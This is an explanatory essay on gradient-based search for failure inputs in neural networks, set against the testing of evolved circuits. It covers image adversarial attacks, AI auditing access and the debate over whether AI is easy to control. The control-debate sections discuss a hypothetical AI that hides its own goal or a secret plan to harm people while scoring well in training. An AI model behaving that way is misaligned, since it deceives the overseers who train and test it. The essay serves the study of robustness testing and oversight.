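# Searching for failure inputs with gradients: what trained networks allow that evolved physical designs do not

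## Evolved designs, trained networks and how each can be tested

Gradient-based failure search is a method of testing neural networks, the programs behind today's language models. The tester picks a failure, uses calculus to work out which small changes to an input would bring the network closer to that failure, makes those changes and repeats. The method is useful because the people who train a network usually cannot say how it works or what it will do on an input they have not tried. Training adjusts the network's numbers, often billions of them, until it performs well, and nobody writes it line by line. Some hardware engineers met a similar difficulty in the 1990s, when they used random variation and selection to produce circuits instead of designing them.

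### A circuit that nobody designed

Adrian Thompson's 1996 conference paper, *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, described the first circuit to evolve directly on a reconfigurable chip. The chip was a grid of small logic cells, and a PC could rewrite the memory bits that set each cell's function and connections. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had to distinguish square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz by holding its output at a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock or outside components to time the signal with, and its cells responded in nanoseconds, about five orders of magnitude faster than the tones repeated.

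Thompson began with fifty random strings of bits. The PC loaded each string onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages on the two tones. Selection depended only on this score. The best string went into the next generation unchanged, and the other 49 came from recombining and mutating parents, with higher-ranked strings more likely to be chosen as parents. The best circuit of the first generation put out 5 volts whatever the input, but by about generation 4,100 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

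Thompson froze cells in the evolved circuit at constant values to see which of them mattered, and found that only 32 did. A few of those had no wired path to the output, yet freezing them made the circuit perform worse, in one case severely. Thompson guessed that they affected their neighbors through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Later attempts to simulate the circuit, and to rebuild it from separate chips, did not reproduce its behavior.

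The circuit was also somewhat fragile. When Thompson loaded the final population onto a different region of the same chip, the circuit that had been fittest lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect there, and a hundred more generations restored perfect performance. During evolution the chip had stayed within 5 degrees of about 31 °C. When Thompson warmed it to 43 °C with a light bulb, the output for the higher tone began dropping briefly to zero. At 23.5 °C, with the laboratory windows open, the output for the lower tone began jumping briefly to 5 volts.

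These failures are not dramatic, but their cause is general. The score measured behavior on one patch of silicon in one temperature range, so any physical effect that helped there raised the score, whether or not it would be present elsewhere. For instance, the circuit's timing depended entirely on the natural speed of its components, which changes with temperature. Thompson proposed selecting circuits based on tests on about ten chips at different temperatures, but conceded that no experiment could cover every combination of conditions. Later work on robust evolved circuits took up this approach.

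### What a clean test record is worth

Behavioral testing means judging a system by running it and observing what it does. A tester mostly has to rely on this for an evolved circuit, so it matters how much a long run of tests without a failure can establish.

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of inputs, and a tester draws N inputs at random. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after N tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/N. Drug researchers call this the rule of three. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, and warns against concluding that a treatment does not cause the suspected harm just because no events were observed.

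The upper bound on the failure rate shrinks slowly. After a thousand tests without a failure it is 0.3%, and after a million it is three in a million. Lowering it to one in a billion takes three billion tests without a failure. A million random tests have about one chance in a thousand of finding a failure that occurs on one input in a billion. On Thompson's chip, where each trial took five seconds, a million tests would have taken 58 days.

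Rare failures matter for language models because so many people use them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) compare typical evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-billion failure happens daily. The same input can also produce different answers, because a model usually picks its words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several small models 313 plainly worded harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer, so a single harmless answer is weak evidence that an input is safe.

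Statistical methods can partly make up for a small sample. Jones and colleagues estimated how likely each test query was to produce the bad behavior, then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities to larger numbers of queries. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. But the method assumes that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which is not true when an adversary chooses queries on purpose. It also assumes that the worst cases in the sample lie on a smooth curve leading to the worse ones outside it, which does not hold for a failure that depends on one odd phrase and has no milder version in nearby queries.

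All of this is average-case testing, which estimates how often a system fails on typical inputs. Worst-case search uses optimization to look for the input that produces the worst behavior, however rare. It needs a way to tell how to change an input that does not fail to bring it closer to one that does.

### Gradients and backpropagation

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024), builds up a neural network from a single unit. The unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple curve to produce its activation. With inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and a bias of 0.5, the sum is 0.87, and an S-shaped curve called the sigmoid turns that into an activation of 0.70. A network consists of many such units in layers, and the activations of one layer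 are the inputs of the next.

Training uses a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is, and a gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. An optimizer repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working back through the network from the output, multiplying rates of change together according to the chain rule of calculus.

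Testers can use the same procedure because backpropagation can compute gradients with respect to a network's inputs as well as its weights. The backpropagation slides from Stanford's deep learning course CS231n give the rules for both gradients in a layer. A tester keeps the weights fixed, replaces the training loss with a measure of how far the network is from a chosen failure, and changes the input to reduce that measure.

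A toy function with two inputs, a and b, is small enough to work through by hand. It first computes an intermediate value u = a + 3b, then the output s = a × u. Suppose its makers want s never to exceed 10. The tester defines the loss as 10 − s, so a negative loss means failure. The tester starts at a = 1 and b = 1, where u = 4, s = 4 and the loss is 6.

The tester works backward from the output s. Because a = 1, s changes at the same rate as u. A change in b changes u three times as fast, so the rate for b is 1 × 3 = 3. Input a affects s directly at a rate of u = 4 and through u at a rate of 1, for a total of 5. The gradient of s is therefore (5, 3), and the gradient of the loss is (−5, −3). The tester multiplies the loss gradient by a step size of 0.2 and moves the inputs in the opposite direction, which raises a from 1 to 2 and b from 1 to 1.6. Now u = 6.8 and s = 13.6, so the tester has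 found a failure after one step.

A step of the same length to a = 0.4 and b = 2 would have lowered s to 2.56, so the increase came from the step's direction. The gradient is only a local estimate. It predicted an output of 10.8, but the true value was 13.6 because the function curves. That error happened to help here, but in a large network a step can also overshoot. The search can also settle at a point where no small change helps while a failure exists elsewhere, so finding no failure doesn't prove that none exists.

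### Text as numbers

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In a later draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use the phrase "thanks for all the", which becomes the vocabulary numbers 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. Each number picks out one row of a large table. That row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. Each layer then updates the list for each position, mixing in information from earlier positions, and the last layer's list is used to compute a probability for every possible next token. The values at any layer are called activations.

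Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, represents each token as an embedding of 16,384 numbers, so a 100-token prompt enters the model as about 1.6 million numbers. A tester who could only run the model would need about 1.6 million extra runs, changing one number slightly each time, to learn how the output responds to each. Backpropagation computes all these rates of change in a single backward pass.

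But real text can produce only the embeddings in the table. In the toy example, suppose a and b had to be whole numbers. The tester would have to round b = 1.6 to 1 or 2. With b = 1 the output is exactly 10, which is still allowed, but with b = 2 it is 16, a failure. Unlike whole numbers, tokens have no order, and a vocabulary of 128,000 allows roughly 10^102 different twenty-token prompts, which is too many to try.

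### What a tester can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classifies testers by their access to the system. Black-box access lets a tester send inputs and see outputs, while white-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access is partial, such as seeing the probabilities behind each output. The paper argues that white-box testers can mount stronger attacks and so learn more about worst-case behavior, though it grants that gradients are harder to use on discrete text and that some black-box methods are competitive on language models. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of evidence in AI auditing, points out that black-box testing works whatever is inside the system, is easy to repeat, and gives results that are faithful to how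 the system behaves in practice.

Thompson's chip does not fit neatly into this scheme. Thompson knew all 1,800 bits and could freeze any cell, much as a tester with white-box access could, but he had no formula leading from the bits to the behavior, because the behavior also depended on stray physical effects that the bits do not record. A neural network does have such a formula. Its weights and the program that runs them determine what it computes, and a copy on another machine computes the same thing apart from rounding. A tester can therefore differentiate a network, which was not possible with the chip.

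Testers use gradients in three main ways. The first is to search for adversarial prompts, which are pieces of text adjusted until the model produces a chosen bad output. Researchers first did this with images, where a pixel can change by a tiny amount. The second is to find maximally activating inputs, which drive a chosen unit or internal feature as high as possible, in the hope of learning what that part of the network responds to. The third is latent-space perturbation, which changes the activations directly instead of the text. This avoids the problem of discrete tokens but may find a failure that no actual text would cause.

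People disagree about how much all this improves on running the system and watching it. One view is that gradients give trained networks a large advantage because they direct a search for failures that would otherwise be blind. Another is that evolved physical designs can be searched almost as well, either by automated trial and error or with a differentiable model fitted to imitate the design. Skeptics about language models hold that gradients lose most of their advantage on text, where a small step in the right direction rarely lands on a real token. The most pessimistic view is that the inputs that trigger some failures can be too well hidden for any feasible search to find, with or without gradients.

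## The view that gradients give trained networks a large advantage

People who hold this view think that differentiating a network makes a guided search for failures practical even when the input has many thousands of parts. They base this on a mathematical result about how much computation a gradient takes. Most of the evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers have used gradients to find failures since about 2013.

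### The cost of a gradient

A tester who can only run a system can still estimate its gradient by changing one input component at a time and dividing each change in the score by the step size, θ. This method, called finite differences, takes n + 1 runs for an input with n components. The estimate is slightly wrong, as Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work. Reducing θ lowers the error caused by the function's curvature, but if θ is too small, rounding errors dominate the result.

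A typical image-recognition network takes a 224-by-224-pixel picture with three color values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. Estimating one gradient therefore takes 150,529 runs. If each run takes a hundredth of a second, that is about 25 minutes, and a search of twenty steps takes more than eight hours.

Backpropagation computes the whole gradient with a small constant multiple of the computation needed to run the program once, however many inputs there are. Gasnikov and colleagues credit this theorem to K. V. Kim, Nesterov and B. V. Cherkassky in 1984, and note that R. Wengert, B. Speelpenning, and W. Baur and V. Strassen had published related ideas between 1964 and 1983. The proof treats a program as a sequence of elementary operations, each of which takes one or two earlier values and returns a new one. The backward pass visits each link between an operation and its arguments once and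 does a fixed amount of work there. The number of links is at most a fixed multiple of the number of operations, so the total work depends on the length of the program and not separately on the number of inputs.

Multiplying n numbers together, for example, takes n − 1 multiplications. The derivative with respect to each number is the product of all the others, and computing each of those products separately would take roughly n² multiplications. The backward pass reuses partial products, so it needs only a fixed multiple of n.

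Computing a gradient takes a small constant multiple of the operations needed to compute the function itself. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives Baur and Strassen's theorem that this multiple is at most five for polynomials. For functions in general, *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts the usual figure at about four to five. If the image gradient takes five times as long as a run, it takes a twentieth of a second instead of 25 minutes, about 30,000 times faster. The main drawback is the memory needed to store intermediate values from the forward run for the backward pass.

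The saving depends on having many inputs. With three adjustable inputs, finite differences need only four runs, so backpropagation would save almost nothing. The theorem also applies only when a program computes the score. Gasnikov and colleagues point out that a physical measurement leaves no record of operations to work back through and is usually inexact. The score for Thompson's chip came from such a measurement. Measurement errors also make finite differences less accurate, because dividing by a small θ magnifies them.

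### Small changes to images

The best-known early use of this cheap gradient is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It starts from an image x that the network classifies correctly, with true label y, and a loss L that is high when the network gets the label wrong. The attack raises this loss by changing the image:

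x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image's color values. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, and ε is the most any value may change. Every value moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the image, no other change within that limit could raise it more.

Such a small change can have a large effect because the network has so many input values. Suppose the loss is equally sensitive to all 150,528 values and only the harmful direction differs from one to the next. Random noise of size ε raises the loss through about half of the values and lowers it through the rest. These effects mostly cancel, leaving a net change that is typically about 388 (the square root of 150,528) times the effect of a single value. The sign method changes every value in its harmful direction,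 so the loss rises by 150,528 times the effect of a single value, or about 388 times the typical change from random noise of the same size. A network can therefore pass many tests with random noise and still fail on the pattern found with the gradient.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ε set to a quarter of the range from black to white. One network that normally misread about 1% of the digits misread 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, setting ε to a tenth of the range produced an error rate of 87%.

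Because a loss is not really a straight line, several small steps do better than one large one. Projected gradient descent, which Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, repeats the sign step and checks the limit each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π moves any value more than ε from the original back to the limit. The search usually starts at a random point within the limit, and a tester can restart it from other points. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses the standard limit of 8 on the 0-to-255 color scale in its CIFAR-10 experiments, with steps of 2.

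Changes within that limit of 8 are hard to see, but in the 2018 experiments they cut an ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 32.7% with the one-step method and to 3.5% with projected gradient descent. Random guessing would have scored 10%. Behavioral testing on ordinary photographs would have made the network look excellent without revealing that such small changes could make it misclassify nearly all of them.

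Madry and colleagues then trained networks on the failures as they found them, a method called adversarial training. An inner search looks for the worst image within the limit, and an outer one adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that image. The network scored 87.3% on unaltered photographs and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. Adversarial training had lowered its accuracy on unaltered photographs by about eight points and raised its accuracy under attack by more than forty.

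### Defenses that only hid the gradient

In the same experiments, a network trained only on images from the one-step method correctly classified 95.1% of that method's images but 0.0% of those made by projected gradient descent. It had learned to resist the images that a single step produced, but other images close to them still made it fail.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined how common this problem was among nine defenses from a leading machine learning conference, all meant to withstand an attacker with white-box access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradients that are useless for the search even though the failures are still there. The paper's attacks broke six of these defenses completely and the seventh partly.

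For example, a defense can round every color value to one of eight levels before the network receives it. A slight change to a value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow. Larger changes can still cross a rounding boundary and fool the network. Athalye and colleagues got around such a defense by using the real rounding step to compute the network's output and a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. The approximation can be as simple as ignoring the rounding. For defenses that altered the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations.

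They also listed signs that a gradient is misleading. One is that a one-step attack beats an attack with many steps. Another is that a black-box attack beats a white-box one, which should not happen if the extra information is useful. A third is that random sampling finds a failure where the gradient search found none. A failed gradient search is weak evidence of safety until a tester has ruled these out.

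As a safeguard, AutoAttack, a later test suite that Croce and Hein published in 2020, combines four attacks that need no tuning by hand. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, lists them as two versions of projected gradient descent, a third gradient method called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Square Attack recolors random square patches of the image and keeps each change that makes the network's answer worse. When Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than fifty defended models, they found that most were less robust than the original papers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

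Square Attack also slightly weakens the argument that gradients save computation. It typically makes a few thousand queries per image, far fewer than the 150,529 runs needed to estimate one full gradient, because it accepts any change that helps instead of estimating a gradient. The 30,000-fold saving is therefore a fair comparison of two ways to compute a gradient, but it exaggerates the gap between search with gradients and search without them.

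### Image robustness in 2025 and 2026

Image classifiers have become more robust to attack, but attacks still cause many errors. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained entries from RobustBench, a public leaderboard with entries up to 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, and 75.28% under AutoAttack at the standard limit on changes to the image. On ImageNet, which is much larger and has a thousand classes, the thirty robust models averaged 46.69% under attack at half that limit.

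Robust models are still less accurate on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared each robust model with a normally trained one of the same or a similar design, and the average drop in accuracy ranged from 3.5 points on the easiest of four benchmarks to 17.5 points on the hardest. Papers on defenses rarely report this drop because they seldom include a normally trained model for comparison.

All these scores are for small changes to existing photographs. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched beyond such changes for pictures that two robust ImageNet models would confidently label differently. They used four models, the best of which scored 79.7% normally and 62.3% under AutoAttack. Their search was evolutionary and used no gradients. It proposed 22 candidates per generation for up to 500 generations, scored each by the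 probabilities the two models gave to their assigned labels, and moved toward the better candidates.

The researchers then asked sixty people to choose between the two labels for each of 1,008 such pictures. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 85% of the time, while each of the four models did so about half the time. The models' average had to be 50%, because the two models in a pair always disagreed, so exactly one of them matched the person on every trial. A more informative result is that seventeen robust models that had no part in creating the pictures agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

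The study supports only part of the case for gradients. It confirms that networks which resist small changes still fail elsewhere, but an evolutionary search was enough to find those failures. The researchers made that search manageable by varying the 130 numbers that control an image generator instead of 150,528 color values. When testers can describe the interesting inputs with so few numbers, gradients save much less searching.

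### Pope and Belrose on control

The 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, by Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, argues more broadly that gradients help developers control AI. It puts the risk that AI causes human extinction at about 1%, partly because developers can use white-box optimization on an AI, which nobody can do to a person or an animal.

The essay compares training an AI with raising a child. Parents can set an example, reward and punish, but they cannot observe or edit the connections in a child's brain, and the child may rebel and do the opposite of what they want. If they could observe and edit every connection, an optimization algorithm could calculate which edits would produce the desired behavior. Developers can do this with a neural network. Pope and Belrose also argue that training would tend to remove a secret plan to harm people, because gradient descent could repurpose the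 circuitry behind the plan for something more useful. Developers can also reset a model and repeat an experiment as often as they like.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group pessimistic about AI risk, objected in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that having a network's weights is very different from understanding how it works. Pope replied that Soares had misread the argument, which was about "whitebox optimization being better at controlling stuff than blackbox optimization" and held even if the person running the optimizer had no idea how the system worked. Pope is right that the optimizer works without such understanding. Backpropagation requires only the network's operations and a score, and the early image attacks worked on networks that nobody could explain.

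Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, suggested that both sides drop the terms "white box" and "black box" and accept two facts. The first is that it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why a language model answered "apple" and not "banana". The second is that anyone with the model can read all its weights and activations and run gradient descent on the weights, which is impossible even with a mouse brain. Byrnes thought that neither fact alone justified optimism or pessimism.

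Byrnes mainly objected that the essay assumes future AI will be trained like today's language models. Byrnes expects a more brain-like kind that keeps learning as it works. Such a system would change during every experiment, so earlier tests might no longer describe it. Byrnes added that a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain's learning process erasing it. Belrose answered that the argument holds for any AI that developers align with white-box optimization, and that developers can include continued learning in their experiments. This reply addresses repeatability better than it addresses secret desires. Belrose questioned why anyone should expect the brain's reward system to erase every such desire, but that does not show that gradient descent would erase them.

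*Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* argues instead that evolution also had "white-box" access to human beings. It directly changed the genes that build the brain, and it produced children who already want food, company and cooperation. On this account, parents have an easy job because evolution did the hard part, and an AI starts without those desires. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but people ended up with a collection of drives rather than that goal. So direct access to a system's design does not guarantee that the system will have the goal it was selected for.

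But evolution's access was different from a developer's. It could change any gene, but it couldn't calculate how each one contributed to success or failure, so it had to try variants and keep those that did well. Thompson's method had the same kind of access to the chip and needed thousands of generations. One commenter on Soares's post drew a similar contrast: gradient descent evaluates every part of a system locally, while evolution doesn't and so is slow to remove useless parts. The evolution analogy therefore fails as a comparison of optimizing power, but it is still a valid reason to worry about what gets optimized, because a precise optimizer will improve whatever score it is given.

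### Shaping a model and finding its failures

The debate conflates two claims about gradients, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that gradients for the weights help developers shape a model. The second is that gradients for the inputs or activations help testers find its failures. Pope and Belrose mostly argue for the first, while testing depends on the second.

Image recognition strongly supports the second claim and gives mixed support to the first. Training with gradients produced a network that classified 95.2% of photographs correctly, and searching with gradients found failures that cut its score to 3.5%. Developers have always had complete access to the weights of such networks, yet the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison still fails on about a quarter of photographs under attack. This is evidence against the idea that white-box access always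 makes behavior easy to control. Still, that failure rate is a large improvement, and it came mostly from training on failures that gradient searches had found.

Finding failures therefore matters for shaping. Gradient descent lowers the loss on the training examples, so it puts no direct pressure on behavior that never raises that loss. *Some quick thoughts* makes this point about an AI that pursues its own goal and scores well in training because it understands that it must. Training would then improve its ability to score well without changing the goal. Pope and Belrose would answer that the circuitry for a hidden plan takes up capacity that training could put to better use. That may be true of a large, wasteful circuit, but it is less convincing for one that also helps the model score well or is too small to matter. If a tester finds an input that triggers the behavior, developers can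 add it to the training data without settling this question first.

Training can also make failures harder to find. For the network that scored 95.1% on one-step attacks and zero on stronger ones, training lowered the measured failure rate partly by making the one-step test worse at finding failures.

Pope and Belrose do not count jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to break its developer's rules, as evidence that AI is hard to control, because a jailbreak is a way for a user to control the model. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher who agreed with them about the value of white-box access, disagreed about jailbreaks in a comment under Byrnes's post. He argued that a developer who wants a model never to produce racist text, whatever the input, has failed if a little adversarial pressure is enough to produce some. Marks's standard is the relevant one for testing, because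 an input that makes the model fail counts no matter who supplies it.

### Access for auditors

If gradients help to find failures, it matters who is allowed to compute them. Outside auditors of leading AI systems have mostly had black-box access. Casper and colleagues consider this insufficient, partly because white-box access allows stronger attacks.

An auditor who sees only outputs often cannot test the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter around it. If it comes from the filter, the model could still be dangerous if someone runs it without the filter. White-box access lets an auditor test the model alone and look at its activations for signs of what it is doing. It also allows fine-tuning, a short period of further training, which can bring out abilities that the model has but does not normally show. None of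 these benefits depends on gradient attacks working well on text. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents, training data and the developer's own test results, which would help them decide what to look for.

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can use a model's weights without taking a copy, in reply to the usual objection that handing over weights risks theft. A developer can provide an interface that runs an auditor's analyses on the model and returns gradients or activations, or it can let the auditor work on secure computers at the developer's site, with legal penalties for leaks.

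## The view that evolved physical designs can be searched almost as well

People who hold this view accept that nobody can run backpropagation through a chip, but they argue that a worst-case search only needs some way to tell which tests come closer to causing a failure. A tester can vary the test conditions, evolve the tests themselves, or fit a differentiable model to the physical object and search the model instead. All three methods work to some extent, but each takes substantial resources and can miss certain failures.

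### Testing at the edge of the operating range

Thompson's tone-discriminating circuit worked reliably only near the temperature at which it had evolved. Thompson later listed seven things that affected it: temperature, power supply, variations in manufacture, packaging, nearby electronics, output load and position on the chip. As Gordon and Bentley recount in *On Evolvable Hardware*, a review of the field, Thompson then let the final population keep evolving on five chips held at the limits of the conditions the circuit was meant to tolerate. Some robustness evolved in four of the five cases.

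Five chips cover few of the possible combinations of the seven factors. If each factor had only two settings, there would be 128 combinations. At five seconds per trial, testing one circuit under all of them would take almost 11 minutes. A population of fifty would need nearly nine hours per generation, not counting the time a chip takes to warm up or cool down.

Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, let the worst condition decide a circuit's score. Silva and Floriano (2009) describe the method in *Aplicação de algoritmos evolutivos em circuitos eletrônicos*, a student report on the experiment. Each candidate ran on four chips that differed in temperature, power supply and other respects. Its score on a chip rose with the gap between its average outputs for the two tones and could fall if the output flickered. With E₁ to E₄ as the scores on the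 four chips, the overall score was

F = min(E₁, E₂, E₃, E₄)

A circuit that was excellent on three chips and useless on the fourth therefore counted as useless. This is a worst-case search, but only over the four sets of conditions the experimenters chose.

The final circuit worked on all four chips, ran for 24 hours without an unwanted change of output, and kept working at −50 °C. Its one weakness was that it took a few cycles to respond when the tone changed. A standard circuit simulator reproduced its behavior by treating the cells as ordinary digital logic, whereas simulations of the 1996 circuit had failed. The experimenters had also supplied a steady 6 MHz clock signal, which evolution could use or ignore, so the worst-case score may not fully explain these results. On a computer of the time, the simulation ran more than 60,000 times slower than the chip, so simulating five seconds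 of operation would take about three and a half days.

Circuits evolved on a single chip are still fragile. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021), Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter evolved an oscillator on a more modern chip and loaded it onto three others of the same model. Two produced no measurable output, and the third oscillated at a completely different frequency. When they heated the original chip to 62 °C, its frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero, then recovered as the chip cooled. Researchers at Bell Labs had already reported in *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) that the frequencies of their evolved circuits depended on temperature and on the individual chip.

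These differences between chips also slow down testing. Whitley and colleagues needed about 3.5 seconds to load each circuit, and they could not split the work among several chips because chips of the same model behaved differently. A simple hand-designed oscillator ran at 9.37 MHz on one chip and 9.91 MHz on another.

### Evolving the tests

Deliberate variation covers only the conditions that somebody thought to vary. Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, instead let simulated evolution choose the tests for sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of steps, each of which compares the numbers at two positions in a list and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Engineers want networks with as few comparisons as possible. For lists of sixteen numbers, the best known network had 65 comparisons in 1962, and human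 designers had reduced this to 60 by 1969.

Hillis first evolved populations of 65,536 sorting networks for up to 5,000 generations, scoring each network by the share of test lists it sorted correctly. All of them started with the same 32 comparisons, which most of the best networks known share. The best result had 65 comparisons. Part of the problem was that after a few generations almost every viable network passed most of the tests, so the scores hardly distinguished better networks from worse ones.

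Hillis then added a second population, the parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test lists, scored by how many of them the network at the same place on a grid failed to sort. Parasites that exposed flaws reproduced, so when many networks shared a weakness, tests that exploited it soon spread. Runs without parasites tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with them showed no sign of getting stuck after tens of thousands. The best network evolved with parasites had 61 comparisons, four fewer than the best evolved without them and one more than the best human design.

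The experiment is good evidence that evolving the tests helps produce better designs. It is weaker evidence that evolved tests find rare failures, because a parasite gets no credit for a list that a network almost fails to sort. The first failure of each kind has to arise by chance before selection can preserve and spread the test that caused it.

Random search was enough here because the tests were quick and there were few possible failures. A network that sorts every list of sixteen zeros and ones will sort any list of sixteen numbers, so 65,536 tests check it completely. Suppose a network that fails on just one of those lists has spread through the whole population. If there are as many parasites as networks, and each parasite carries ten random tests, they run 655,360 tests per generation and will almost certainly find the flaw within one generation. On Thompson's chip, at five seconds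 per trial, that many tests would take 38 days.

The contest between the two populations can also break down if every network fails every test, because all the networks then have the same score and selection cannot favor any of them. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) calls this disengagement and tries to prevent it by making the tests, or parasites, less virulent, so that they do not gain most by winning every time. Its results on sorting networks suggested that this can help. The opposite breakdown is worse for a tester. If the system passes every test, all the tests score zero, and evolution does no better than random sampling until a test happens to make the system fail.

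### Fitting a model and searching it

A surrogate model, which is a differentiable imitation of a system nobody can differentiate, can show a tester how to change an input before any test has failed. The tester records how the real object responds to many inputs and trains a neural network to predict those responses. The tester then uses the network's gradients to design an input that should produce an extreme response, and tries it on the real object. Engineers can also combine surrogates with evolving tests. Kim, Wong and Lipson (2009), in *Automated synthesis of resilient and tamper-evident analog circuits*, used surrogates and coevolution to produce circuits that could withstand partial short circuits and partial disconnections, then built and tested them.

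Some striking demonstrations of surrogate search come from neuroscience, where the system being searched evolved naturally. Experimenters looked for images that would make a visual neuron fire as strongly as possible. A high firing rate is not a failure, but finding an image that produces one is similar to finding a failure input, because there are far too many images to try and experimenters can't directly compute how the neuron's response changes with each pixel.

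In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), Walker, Sinz and colleagues recorded neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice. They fitted a network with three shared layers and a separate linear step for each neuron. They then used the network to design the image that should excite each neuron most, and showed these images to the mice. They reported in a preprint, *Inception in visual cortex*, that the designed images excited their target neurons significantly more than the best images from linear models did.

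Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo did a similar experiment on macaque monkeys in the same year. They recorded from V4, an intermediate stage of the visual system, and built their surrogate on AlexNet, an image-recognition network. The designed images typically drove a chosen recording site about 39% above its highest response to hundreds of naturalistic images. The researchers also designed images to excite one site while keeping others quiet, and these worked better than naturalistic images, though not perfectly.

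Also in 2019, Carlos Ponce and colleagues searched without modeling the neuron. They recorded from macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a later stage of the visual system, and used a generator, a network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. A genetic algorithm produced lists, the monkey saw the pictures, and the algorithm kept and recombined the lists that made the neuron fire most. The resulting pictures activated neurons more strongly than large numbers of natural images did.

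The search probably worked in large part because of the generator. Its designers had trained it on more than a million photographs, and a follow-up study, *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, explains that it can also produce unfamiliar combinations of contours, colors and textures. So the search covered a wide range of pictures without adjusting every pixel. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, tested the method on units in artificial networks, where they could run far more trials than on real neurons. The method often found a picture that excited a unit more than any of over a million photographs did.

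These experiments support the claim that a search can go well beyond ordinary inputs without a true gradient. They don't show whether surrogates or evolution work better, because the three teams studied different brain areas and, in one case, a different species. All three searches also had a graded score to follow, since a neuron that fires a little more is a little closer to the target, whereas a circuit that works perfectly until it suddenly fails provides no such score.

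### Where a surrogate goes wrong

A surrogate is least reliable far from the data used to fit it, and a tester looking for unusual failures has to search there. Bashivan and colleagues measured this effect in their model, which accounted for about 89% of the explainable variation in responses to naturalistic images but only about 54% for designed images.

A search can predict a failure that does not exist. Suppose a device turns an input x into an output of 4x − x², and its makers want the output never to exceed 10. A tester who does not know the formula tries x = 0, 0.5 and 1, and measures outputs of 0, 1.75 and 3. The best straight line through these points is 3x + 0.08, which predicts a failure at x = 3.4. The real output there is only about 2, and the device's output never exceeds 4 for any input.

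One trial on the real device exposes this false alarm. The opposite mistake, predicting safe behavior where the real device fails, is more dangerous because nothing directs the search there and nobody runs the trial that would reveal the error. A tester can therefore trust a failure that the surrogate found and the real device confirmed, but should put little weight on a surrogate search that found nothing.

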